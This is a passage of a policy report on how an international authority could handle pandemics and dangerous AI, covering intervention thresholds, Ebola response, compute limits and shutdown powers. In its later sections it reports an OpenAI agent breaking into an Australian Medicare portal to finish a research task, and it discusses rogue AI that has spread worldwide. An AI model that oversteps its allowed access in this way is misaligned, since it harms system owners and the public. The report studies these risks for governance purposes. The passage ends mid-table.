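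Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the failure of the Baruch Plan with the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The MIRI draft resembles the treaty more than the Baruch Plan. It gives the United States and China equal power, which makes the terms fairer between them but also means the Council can never rule against either.

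The draft partly avoids this problem by letting a single member take Protective Action on "credible evidence", which the Council reviews afterwards. Since the Council needs consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding that its own action had been unjustified. The draft therefore relies on each great power to restrain the other, much as nuclear deterrence does. The original Acheson–Lilienthal report aimed to expose a violation early enough for others to respond, which seems more realistic than Baruch's promise of certain punishment.

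### When the expected loss justifies acting

Whoever decides will also need to know how much evidence is enough. One simple rule is to intervene if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the danger is real, *e* is the chance that acting averts it, *L* is the loss if nobody averts it, and *C* is the cost of acting. Suppose that the danger would kill all 8 billion people, that intervention works half the time, and that it costs a million lives, as a short war might. The rule then favours intervention if *p* exceeds 1 million ÷ (0.5 × 8 billion), which is 0.025 percent, or one chance in 4,000.

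No intelligence agency can reliably tell a chance of one in 4,000 from one in 400,000. A single forged document, like those purporting to show that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger, could push an estimate over the threshold. Counting future generations makes the problem much worse. Bostrom has estimated that Earth could support at least 10^16 future lives, and using that figure for *L* lowers the threshold to one in 5 billion.

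The rule can even justify intervention without any specific evidence. In the earlier example, 5 of 10,000 laboratories were dangerous, so each had a 0.05 percent chance of being dangerous before screening. If every dangerous laboratory would otherwise kill everyone, that chance is twice the threshold for intervening. Applied to each laboratory, the rule would justify 10,000 interventions with a combined toll of 10 billion deaths, more than the world's population.

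This absurd result comes from treating each case as if it were the only one. The calculation counts all of humanity as saved in every case, although stopping one deadly laboratory saves nobody if the other four carry on. A correct value of *e* would account for the other dangers and be much lower.

*C* is also easy to underestimate. If attacking a site in a nuclear-armed state carried a 5 percent chance of a war that killed 2 billion people, that risk would add 100 million expected deaths to *C* and raise the threshold to about 2.5 percent.

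Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and that regulators in fields such as nuclear power already guard against risks hundreds of times less likely. This is a good argument for setting strict rules in advance, which mostly cost money, but a much weaker one for attacking a particular data centre, because the 10 percent is a rough estimate for AI development as a whole.

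The rule also compares acting now with never acting, but the authority could often wait for better evidence. Suppose an inspection would settle the matter in five days, and a real danger would have a 1 percent chance of becoming unstoppable in that time. Waiting then gives up only 1 percent of the benefit of acting and avoids a needless intervention if the alarm is false. With the original figures, acting at once is better only if *p* exceeds about 2.4 percent, roughly a hundred times the first threshold. If the chance of being too late is 50 percent, the threshold falls to 0.05 percent. The amount of evidence the authority should demand therefore depends heavily on how long it can safely wait.

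### Standards, steps and time limits

Courts deal with a similar problem by requiring stronger proof for more serious consequences. An authority could do the same, using voting rules like those above:

| Step | Evidence | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand an explanation | one credible report | the authority's head | answer due within five days |
| Inspect the site | a credible report and no convincing answer | goes ahead unless a large majority objects | access within 24 hours |
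| Suspend the work | a serious violation is more likely than not | the authority's head | lapses after thirty days unless the council renews it |
| Seize or destroy equipment | clear evidence from independent sources | a large majority of the council | public review afterwards |
| Use force | the same, plus proof that milder steps would fail or come too late | the Security Council | ends when the danger does |

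Suspending work for a month is mostly reversible, so one official could reasonably order it on weaker evidence than destroying the laboratory would require. The last row still includes the veto because nobody has found a way to get the great powers to give it up.

Clear rules reduce how much the authority has to prove. The MIRI draft presumes that unauthorised AI development above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so investigators would only have to show that a training run was over the limit, which is much easier than proving what its developers intended. But the same presumption would apply to a university slightly over the limit as to a secret military project. The draft requires Protective Actions to be necessary and proportionate but does not define the "credible evidence" that would justify them.

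If the authority had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, a violator with a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run long before the deadline for an explanation. The authority would therefore need permission to skip steps in urgent cases, but this would give every official who wanted to avoid a vote a reason to call a case urgent. Requiring the official to publish the evidence afterwards, as far as secrecy allowed, would discourage this but not prevent it.

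Time limits help because an emergency measure ends unless its supporters win a vote to extend it. But a laboratory can wait for the measure to expire, since a frozen virus or a saved AI model will still be usable after thirty days. The authority would therefore have to use that time to find out whether the danger was real.

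## What it would do in an outbreak

In an outbreak, the number of people to treat and trace grows while officials decide what to do. Suppose a new virus has infected 100 people and cases double every four days, roughly as COVID-19 cases did in many countries in March 2020. A delay of *t* days multiplies the cases by 2^(*t*/4), so a two-week delay turns 100 cases into about 1,130. If each patient has had 20 close contacts, the number of people to trace rises from 2,000 to more than 22,000. At the same doubling rate, three months of undetected spread, like that before Congo's Ebola outbreak in 2026, would in theory turn one case into almost 6 million.

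Ebola itself is much slower. Congo had 808 confirmed cases on 14 June 2026, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa (2026), and 2,124 on 15 July, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). Cases doubled about every 22 days, so a two-week delay meant only one and a half times as many. An authority against existential risks would have to be ready for the faster kind of virus, but nearly all the experience it could learn from comes from slower or milder ones.

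### How fast countries respond now

The usual yardstick is the 7-1-7 target. It allows seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the public health authorities, and seven more days to complete the early response. That response consists of seven actions:

- send investigators
- assess how large and severe the outbreak is
- confirm the cause in a laboratory
- start treatment and infection control in health facilities
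- start protective measures in the affected communities
- inform the public
- set up a body to coordinate the work

Most outbreaks miss the 7-1-7 target. In the five-country study *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, 11 of 41 events met all three parts. The 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026) gives results for more countries, and *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* gives results for Thailand alone.

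| Outbreaks | Number | Met the full target |
|---|---|---|
| Five countries, 2018–2022 | 41 | 27% |
| Vaccine-preventable diseases, 12 countries | 109 | 23% |
| Other outbreaks, 20 countries | 484 | 40% |
| Thailand, 2024–2025 | 827 | 50% |

The world as a whole probably does worse than these figures suggest. Officials in the five countries chose which events to review, and Thailand had complete dates for only 58 percent of its outbreaks. The target also measures how soon a response starts, not whether it works. If cases double every four days, an outbreak will still have grown about thirteenfold by the fifteenth day when responders exactly meet all three deadlines.

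In the five-country study, officials usually began responding within a day of hearing about an outbreak but often took more than a week to finish all seven actions. The most common obstacle to detection was that health workers did not suspect the disease. An international headquarters can do little about that except pay for training and tests.

The response to the 2026 Ebola outbreak missed the 7-1-7 target, even counting from the first known case. That patient, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April, and laboratory confirmation came on 15 May, according to WHO (2026). Confirmation alone took 21 days, whereas 7-1-7 allows 15 for the entire sequence. The virus had probably been spreading since February.

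### What the WHO can and cannot do

The WHO can do some of the work of an outbreak response itself, but most of it depends on governments.

| Step | What the WHO can do alone | What depends on governments | What the authority would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the disease | ask a government to verify a report | tests and investigations on the spot | mobile laboratories and a standing right of entry |
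| Samples and sequences | coordinate laboratories and pass on data | whether anyone shares the virus | a duty to share within a day or two |
| Field teams | find volunteers and supplies | permission to enter and work | its own staff, with visas agreed in advance |
| Isolation and travel | publish advice | quarantine and border controls | binding rules for the worst outbreaks |
| Vaccines and drugs | convene experts and help design trials | permission for trials, and most of the funding | contracts with manufacturers before an outbreak |
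| Money | spend its contingency fund | everything beyond that | a much larger reserve |

### Confirming the disease

The WHO heard on 5 May about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a gold-mining town in north-eastern Congo, where four health workers had died within four days. Kapila (2026), in *DRC's Ebola Lessons*, argues that these deaths were a classic sign of a disease like Ebola, because malaria and typhoid usually don't kill the people who nurse patients. A rapid response team investigated on 13 May, eight days after the alert.

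The first 20 samples tested negative because the standard Ebola test cannot detect Bundibugyo virus. Officials had to send samples across the country to the national laboratory in Kinshasa, where a broader genetic test found the virus in eight of them. Think Global Health (2026) reports that the WHO waited for this confirmation before announcing the outbreak. By then there were 246 suspected cases, about five times as many as when health officials announced the West African epidemic in March 2014.

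An authority could save most of those ten days by treating any unexplained cluster of deaths among health workers as a dangerous infection until tests showed otherwise. Its staff would fly in with protective equipment and a portable sequencer, which can identify a virus that nobody thought to test for. Most of these trips would prove unnecessary, but they would do far less harm than losing a week in a real outbreak. The host government would still have to let the team in, and a mining town in a war zone may be hard to reach even with permission.

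### Sharing the virus

Scientists need the genetic sequence of a new virus to design tests and vaccines, and often need physical samples to check that they work. A Chinese laboratory published the genome of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020. The first volunteer in Moderna's vaccine trial received a dose based on that genome 65 days later.

Governments sometimes have good reasons to withhold virus samples. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratories, because companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 states agreed on a scheme for sharing flu viruses and vaccines, but it does not cover other diseases.

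The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025, is meant to extend this bargain. Countries would quickly share pathogens that could cause a pandemic and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20 percent of their vaccines, drugs and tests available to the WHO, at least half of this as a donation. An annex on "pathogen access and benefit-sharing" is meant to set out the details, and PAHO says states cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex.

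At the end of 2026 the annex is still unfinished. Negotiators missed the original deadline, and on 22 May 2026 the Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the African countries and the European Union proposed rival systems in July. Both include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network and binding contracts with users of pathogen data. They differ on where to keep the data, who may see it, and when a company starts to owe something in return.

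The contracts are particularly difficult. Poorer countries fear that a company that can download a sequence freely will have no reason to sign a contract, while drug companies fear that paperwork will slow their research. More than 80 states have proposed standard contracts. Others would prefer the annex to set minimum terms and leave the WHO to negotiate with each manufacturer. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing basic matters such as the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential". They met again in November and repeated their aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

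Even then, 60 countries would have to ratify the agreement before it came into force. The United States took no part in the final negotiations in 2025, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*, and has since left the WHO. The agreement states that it gives the WHO no power to order travel bans, lockdowns or vaccination. The agreement would therefore help an authority get samples and distribute vaccines, but would not give it power to issue orders.

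Publishing the genome of an engineered virus could help someone else make it, so the authority might at first give the full sequence only to approved laboratories. That secrecy would not last long in a large outbreak, because any hospital with a patient and a sequencer could read the genome. Holding the sequence back would also delay tests and vaccines, so it would probably make sense only while the outbreak was small enough to stop without them.

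### Sending people

The WHO finds most of its outside experts through the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which it helped set up in 2000. When a country wants help, the WHO asks more than 300 institutions, including universities, public health agencies and charities, to lend epidemiologists, laboratory scientists and other specialists. The institutions can refuse, and the host country must approve anyone they send.

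The newer Global Health Emergency Corps is a scheme to help countries train their own emergency workers, connect the people who lead them, and send staff across borders when a neighbour needs them. The WHO first activated it in October 2024, for mpox. Fifteen countries rehearsed their response to an imaginary virus in a two-day exercise in April 2025. The scheme should make it easier to find the right people, but it is not the standing force its name suggests. These people still work for their own governments, which may want to keep them at home in a pandemic.

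The West African Ebola epidemic shows what can happen when no force is ready to respond. Officials announced the outbreak in March 2014, and in June the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) warned that it was out of control. The WHO did not declare an international emergency until 8 August, when there were already about 1,700 cases.

On 19 September the UN General Assembly created the UN Mission for Ebola Emergency Response, the first UN mission for a health emergency. By then cases had passed 5,000. The mission, based in Ghana, aimed to isolate 70 percent of patients and bury 70 percent of the dead safely within 60 days. It had to recruit staff, find offices and agree on its role while the epidemic was at its worst. Some of the outside help arrived after the peak. American troops built 11 treatment centres in Liberia, which together treated only 28 Ebola patients. The epidemic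 eventually caused more than 28,600 cases and 11,325 deaths.

The UN closed its Ebola mission in July 2015. A panel that reviewed the WHO's performance advised strengthening the WHO rather than creating another such mission in a future health emergency. An authority that already had staff, vehicles and a chain of command would avoid the months of delay that the UN faced, which is perhaps the best practical argument for setting one up before it is needed.

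The authority would need the power to assign tasks to other agencies, or at least a complete list of what each was doing, because more people do not necessarily mean a better response. *DRC's Ebola Outbreak* (2026), the second part of the Health Policy Watch column, reports that four months into the 2026 Ebola outbreak, nobody could say for sure how many agencies were responding or how many people they employed. In November, MSF complained that front-line workers had "empty hands and empty pockets" despite the large sums donated, according to Cullinan's *Six Months Into Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak, Conflict Is Biggest Obstacle To Response* (2026).

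Violence can quickly undo the work of containing an outbreak. In November 2026 rebels attacked the town of Cantine-Aloya, killing 66 people, including three health workers, and burning three health facilities. Three Ebola patients and 1,000 contacts fled. Yet Kapila found the evidence inconclusive on how much of the failure in Congo is due to conflict, citing researchers who found no significant short-term correlation between violence and the spread of the virus in an earlier epidemic.

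Armed guards can protect a clinic from attack, but they cannot make a frightened family report a sick child. During the 2018–2020 epidemic in eastern Congo, MSF argued that using police to enforce health measures was driving patients into hiding. A force meant to close laboratories would be poorly suited to winning families' cooperation, and one nicknamed the "x-risk police" might be especially tempted to rely on guards instead.

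### Isolation and travel

For Bundibugyo virus, the WHO recommended isolating patients, checking their contacts daily for 21 days, and screening travellers as they left affected countries. It advised against suspending flights or refusing entry to travellers (WHO, *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). In 2014 dozens of governments ignored similar advice and refused entry to people who had recently been in the worst-affected countries.

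Uganda showed that ordinary measures could work against the same virus. It detected imported cases in May, quarantined contacts, and postponed a religious festival that can attract up to two million people. By July, when it began the countdown to the end of the outbreak, it had reported no new cases since 21 June. WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) commends the government for controlling the virus rapidly. But Uganda started with a few known cases, a great advantage over Congo, which had hundreds and did not know where many of the patients had caught the virus.

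In Congo, responders were still reaching only 79 to 84 percent of contacts in the autumn, against a target of 95 percent, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Congo had 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths by 2 December. New confirmed cases averaged about 87 a day between mid-July and late August, and about 69 a day from then until 2 December. The response may have stopped the epidemic from accelerating, though a shortage of tests could also explain the fall in new confirmed cases.

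For a much more infectious virus, closing borders might be worth the damage. Each time a country halves the number of infected arrivals, it delays its epidemic by roughly the time cases abroad take to double. If that is four days, stopping 90 percent of infected travellers gains about 13 days, and stopping 99 percent gains about 27. New Zealand did better than that in 2020 by combining a closed border with quarantine and a strict lockdown. By the end of 2021, when most adults had been vaccinated, it had recorded only about 50 COVID-19 deaths. But few countries are islands, and in Congo the International Organization for Migration found 71 people with Ebola on informal routes that the authorities were not watching.

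A power to close borders would also discourage governments from reporting outbreaks. After South African scientists announced the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for its honesty. An authority that could order travel restrictions should therefore compensate countries that report early. This would be worth the money even if it led countries to report only a few days sooner.

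### Vaccines and drugs

When Congo declared the outbreak in May 2026, Bundibugyo virus had no licensed vaccine or treatment. In November, expert groups convened by the WHO recommended adding two vaccines designed for the virus to an existing trial, according to WHO's *Two new candidate vaccines to join Ebola trial as treatment research advances* (2026). PBS News' *A new vaccine being tested in Congo aims to halt the spread* (2026) reports that the first people to test a new vaccine received it on 30 November, 199 days after the declaration.

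Congo's previous Ebola outbreak, in 2025, involved the more common Zaire species, for which there is a licensed vaccine. It ended within three months, after 64 cases. That outbreak was in a different part of the country, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but having the vaccine ready certainly helped.

Preparation could speed up development of the next vaccine considerably. Companies could develop prototype vaccines for each family of viruses and complete the early safety trials in advance, then adapt the closest prototype when a new virus appeared. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready for emergency use within 100 days of a new virus being identified. The authority could sign contracts with manufacturers before an outbreak, as the WHO did for pandemic flu vaccines. It could also keep factories on standby.

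Even a vaccine that arrived in a hundred days would be too slow on its own. If cases doubled every four days, one case would become 33 million in that time. Until the vaccine arrived, the authority would have to rely on isolation, good masks and cleaner indoor air. It should therefore stockpile reusable respirators for the people who run hospitals, power stations, water systems and food supplies. These respirators work against any airborne virus, including a new one.

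### Money for the first weeks

The WHO created its Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015, after the delays in West Africa, and can release up to 500,000 dollars from it within 24 hours. By 20 May, Director-General Tedros had approved a total of 3.9 million dollars from the fund for the 2026 Ebola response, according to WHO. In June the WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) asked donors for 518 million dollars for the next six months (WHO, 2026), a rate of spending that would use up 3.9 million dollars in less than a day and a half.

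Donors can also reduce their pledges. In late May, Africa CDC alleged that pledges had fallen from $500 million to $290 million in a week, Think Global Health reported. An authority with a reserve could start work without waiting for donors. It would need about $170 million to cover the first two months of a plan like the one for Ebola.

The rules for spending the reserve would matter as much as its size. In 2017 the World Bank launched a scheme that included insurance meant to pay out automatically in an epidemic. The insurance paid nothing for the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in Congo, which killed about 2,300 people, because the terms required at least 20 deaths in a second country. The authority's head should be able to spend a limited amount on suspicion alone. Some of that money should go straight to local health offices, because the 7-1-7 Alliance identifies their slow access to money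 as one reason for late responses.

### If somebody released the virus

If an attack or a laboratory accident may have caused the outbreak, the authority needs a criminal inquiry as well as a medical one. Doctors want to share samples immediately and can act on a probable diagnosis, but police have to prove who handled each sample and may want to keep their findings from suspects.

Without a criminal inquiry, officials can miss an attack. In 1984, 751 people in The Dalles, Oregon, fell ill with salmonella after eating in local restaurants. Health officials blamed poor hygiene among restaurant staff. A year later, investigators found the same strain in a laboratory belonging to a religious commune, whose members had contaminated salad bars to keep voters at home during a local election.

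Even when everyone knows about an attack, the two inquiries can interfere with each other. After someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Iowa State University destroyed its old anthrax cultures as a precaution, with the FBI's permission, and so lost possible evidence. The FBI also took advice from Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax expert whom it later named as the attacker. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him.

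Medical teams could divide each early sample in two, use one half for diagnosis and seal the other with a record of everyone who handled it. The authority could also keep advisers who worked at a laboratory that might be the source away from the evidence. Doctors should ask the police whether to expect further releases, since an attacker may strike several cities or choose a strain that resists the usual drugs.

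After a laboratory accident, the person who caused it is often the quickest source of information. In 2004 two researchers at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS in separate accidents, and one of them infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who passed the virus on to others. The institute could have prevented most of the later cases if it had recognised the first infection at once. Air crash investigators look for causes and leave blame to the courts, which encourages pilots to report their mistakes. The authority could similarly protect laboratory workers who report an accident promptly, but not managers who conceal one.

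The existing international mechanism covers only suspected attacks. Since 1987, any UN member has been able to ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The Secretary-General has no permanent inspectors for this and draws on a list of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated. Teams have investigated alleged chemical attacks in Mozambique, Azerbaijan and Syria, but nobody has yet used the mechanism for a biological one.

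A UN investigation can also be slow to start. Syria asked for one in March 2013, but disagreements about which incidents to include kept the inspectors out of Damascus until 18 August. The much larger attack on Ghouta happened three days later, and they could investigate it quickly because they were already in the city. They had a mandate to establish whether chemical weapons had been used, but not by whom.

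NTI's proposed Joint Assessment Mechanism would bring together doctors, geneticists and security experts to compare natural, accidental and deliberate explanations for an outbreak. The WHO can already study the origin of any outbreak, but it is not a security agency. The UN Secretary-General's mechanism requires an allegation that someone used a weapon. Making that allegation is a serious diplomatic step, and a government may not want to accuse a neighbour when an animal market could be to blame. The new mechanism could start work without an accusation, but a government with something to hide would probably refuse to let the mechanism's investigators visit.

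An authority with its own right of entry could visit anyway, but it should keep its investigators out of the medical teams. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis vaccination campaign in Abbottabad, Pakistan, while trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living there. The news strengthened rumours that vaccinators were spies, and militants who already opposed the polio campaign killed dozens of health workers and their guards over the following years. If people think their doctors are also gathering evidence for the police, some will hide their symptoms, and the authority will learn of the next outbreak later.

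## What it would do about a dangerous AI project or an AI out of control

People can usually stop an AI project by switching off its computers, which is much easier than stopping a virus that has started to spread. This no longer works once an AI system has copied itself to machines its owners don't control. An authority would therefore try to stop dangerous projects before they produced such a system, but it would need a plan in case that failed.

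### Limits on training

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. Miotti and Wasil proposed two limits for everyone outside MAGIC, their multinational consortium. Nobody else could train a model using more than 10^24 FLOP, which they described as roughly the scale of ChatGPT in 2023. A company exceeding a lower "danger threshold", for which they gave no number, would first have to convince a regulator that its model was safe.

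This second rule is called "gating critical experiments". The voluntary policies that AI companies were adopting in 2023 let development continue until tests showed that a model was dangerous. Under gating, a company would have to prove safety before proceeding, as the builder of a nuclear reactor must.

Miotti and Wasil suggest that such a proof could include a convincing case that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and evidence that defeating its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. They concede that AI experts don't yet know how to demonstrate safety in this way. Reactor engineers can estimate risks from past failures of parts, but there is no record of superintelligences to learn from. Under gating, strict regulators would in effect ban everything above the danger threshold, while regulators under pressure from a large company might accept weak evidence.

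The MIRI draft relies less on regulators' judgement and more on numbers:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | banned |
| Other training above 10^22 FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | unrestricted |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | only at declared, monitored sites |
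| Research into better training methods | restricted |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so they propose limiting computation instead. Arms control has used similar proxies, such as the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. The cap hindered work on larger warheads without requiring anyone to judge each design.

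For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data, and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would have to come to the site and approve the run in writing. But 16 H100s can complete a run of 10^22 FLOP in about a week. If renting one chip costs 3 dollars an hour, the run costs about 8,400 dollars, so many university departments could afford several a year. The authority could not send two inspectors to every run, so it would have to make heavy use of a clause that lets the Coalition Technical Body approve whole categories of training, such as medical AI, in advance.

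### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of 16 unmonitored chips is meant to make a forbidden run impractically slow. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format, and a training run might use half of that capacity. Sixteen H100s would then perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5 ≈ 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

At that speed the chips would need about 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, or four years, to reach 10^24 FLOP. With 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but good enough for much of the work, they run twice as fast and need two years. Scher and colleagues use the faster figure, which is the safer assumption.

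The 16-chip limit is much better at stopping people from building a new model than from modifying an existing one. A cluster of 16 chips would reach the limit for further training, 10^23 FLOP, in only ten weeks. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of these. Somebody with 16 legal, unmonitored chips, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, could therefore break the treaty by training one of these models further. For this to take two years as well, the draft would have to allow fewer than two unmonitored chips.

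A government that openly abandoned the agreement could use a large data centre instead of small clusters. If it expelled the inspectors from one with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run a hundred times over the limit in about 12 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries might have little time to respond. Scrapping the existing chips and the factories that make them might give those countries a decade or more of warning, but people could no longer use AI systems that are already safe enough. The draft keeps the chips and lets the Executive Council cap how many new ones the world makes each year.

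### How better methods weaken the limits

Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year, because developers find better methods. If this continued, a fixed limit would soon permit models it was meant to prevent. The table shows how this would affect a model that needs 10^24 FLOP when the agreement begins.

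| Years later | FLOP needed for an equally capable model | Time on 16 H100s | Unmonitored H100s that would keep the time at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 8 months | 5 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 12 weeks | 2 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 27 days | less than 1 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 days | less than 0.1 |

After a little over four years, developers could train such a model with less than 10^22 FLOP, so they would not even have to report it. The authority could keep lowering the limits, but within three years it would have to monitor single chips, and eventually ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

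The two proposals illustrate the problem. MAGIC's cap dates from October 2023 and the MIRI draft's from November 2025, and both are 10^24 FLOP. At a threefold gain each year, the same computation bought about ten times as much in late 2025, so the later limit is in effect ten times looser. (Miotti and Wasil did expect MAGIC to revise its cap.)

Research progress would loosen the limits over time, which is the main reason for restricting research. Scher and colleagues say such restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to keep the limits useful for decades. The rules would cover new model designs and training methods but leave room for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. If the restrictions slowed progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, the limits would take 25 years, rather than about four, to loosen by a factor of a hundred.

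An AI able to do much of the research could undo this by discovering better methods inside a monitored data centre, where it would appear to be doing permitted work. The draft mainly controls training, and Scher and colleagues say that once such a system exists, governments would also have to control how people run it. In 2025 they noted that some large technology companies said AI wrote a substantial share of their code. A limit on training will achieve less by itself the longer governments wait.

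### Switching a system off

If a dangerous system is already running, somebody has to notice it, warn the right people and shut it down. Miotti and Wasil propose starting with a national "kill switch". Companies would register every large AI project with the government. A small government team would watch for danger and have a direct line to the companies' executives and researchers. In an emergency, the team would tell the company or its cloud provider to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. MAGIC would later do the same internationally.

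They also propose a drill every few months. Officials might pretend that someone had found a way to launch very dangerous cyberattacks with ChatGPT, then work with OpenAI to take it offline for a few minutes. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal. A drill would show how long a shutdown takes, whether the company can be reached at night, and which hospitals and businesses cannot cope without the system. Officials should know this before they have to switch it off for a month.

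Interest in international intervention extends beyond Western campaigners. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) lists contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the University of Cambridge. According to the paper, the world has no mechanism it can activate quickly to halt dangerous AI research. It proposes joint measures for potential catastrophes, including suspending the research, restricting the flow of money and technology, and stopping a system's deployment. It would put the UN at the centre of AI governance, but its outline of the emergency mechanism does not specify who would declare an emergency or what would happen if a government refused to act.

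The MIRI draft mentions a more direct method, which is to build chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely if it cannot verify how their owner is using them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing chips secure enough for this would take two to five years. They think modifying existing chips might take another year or two, if the authority already knew where they were. Until then, inspectors would have to check on site that the chips were off. The United States and China could presumably each veto the disabling of their own chips. The mechanism would also be an attractive target, because anyone who stole the codes could switch off a large part of the world's AI.

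A shutdown order works only if the system runs on computers that somebody can find. It cannot retrieve a model that thousands of people have downloaded or a thief has copied. This is a good reason to better protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as Somani, Friedman and colleagues' *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends.

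### The Medicare breach

A shutdown power might have helped in Australia in June 2026. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026), the government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in.

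The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The first draws on documents released in parliament, and the second is a blog post that relies largely on reporting by the *Guardian*.

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | the agent enters the portal | 0 |
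| by 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | the agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | they confirm the weakness and tell Australia's cyber-intelligence agency | 88 |
| about 19 September | the prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

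OpenAI discovered the breach while reviewing old agent runs after another incident in July involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. It later said it had wanted to finish investigating before giving a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

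On the day of the breach, OpenAI could have stopped the agent and Services Australia could have closed the hole in its website, but neither knew that anything was wrong. OpenAI found out in mid-August, when Services Australia was still unaware. After the email arrived, the information took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office, partly because staff checked the inbox only once a day.

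An authority could have shortened the later delays. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 24 hours of finding it, to an office staffed at all times, the prime minister's office could have heard by about 13 August, 37 days earlier than it did. But this rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. The 24-hour deadline in the International Health Regulations has the same weakness.

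Shutting the agent down in August would probably have achieved nothing, because the run was almost certainly over. The authority could still have suspended similar agents at OpenAI until the company had fixed its controls, and told other developers to search their own records. The MIRI draft would let the Technical Body pause a whole class of training runs, which is the right sort of power, but it would not apply if OpenAI was only testing the agent. An emergency body should therefore be able to suspend any use of a model, including internal tests.

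Stopping the breach while it was happening would have required software that watched the agent's connections and cut them off automatically. The company is in the best position to run such software. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and a detector that wrongly flagged one run in a million would produce a thousand false alarms per billion. An international office could not investigate them all, but it could set standards for the companies' monitoring and check samples of their records. It would have to trust the companies to find most incidents themselves.

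The direct damage was minor. An authority against existential risks should not treat every such breach as an emergency, but it should still hear about them. The agent broke into a government computer to complete a harmless task, and a more capable agent that behaved the same way could do much more damage.

Services Australia also had the advantage of an email from OpenAI explaining what had happened. In a real loss of control, the attack might come from computers in several countries, with no company admitting responsibility. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played a committee of senior American national security officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who or what was behind the attack proved essential for planning an international response. A government that mistakenly blamed a rival state for an accident could start a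 war.

### The last resort

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice if an AI had already spread around the world and threatened humanity.

| Measure | Intended effect | Main cost | Likely reason for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, which produce an electromagnetic pulse | damage the electronics the AI runs on | ruined power grids, and possibly nuclear war | buildings shield many computers |
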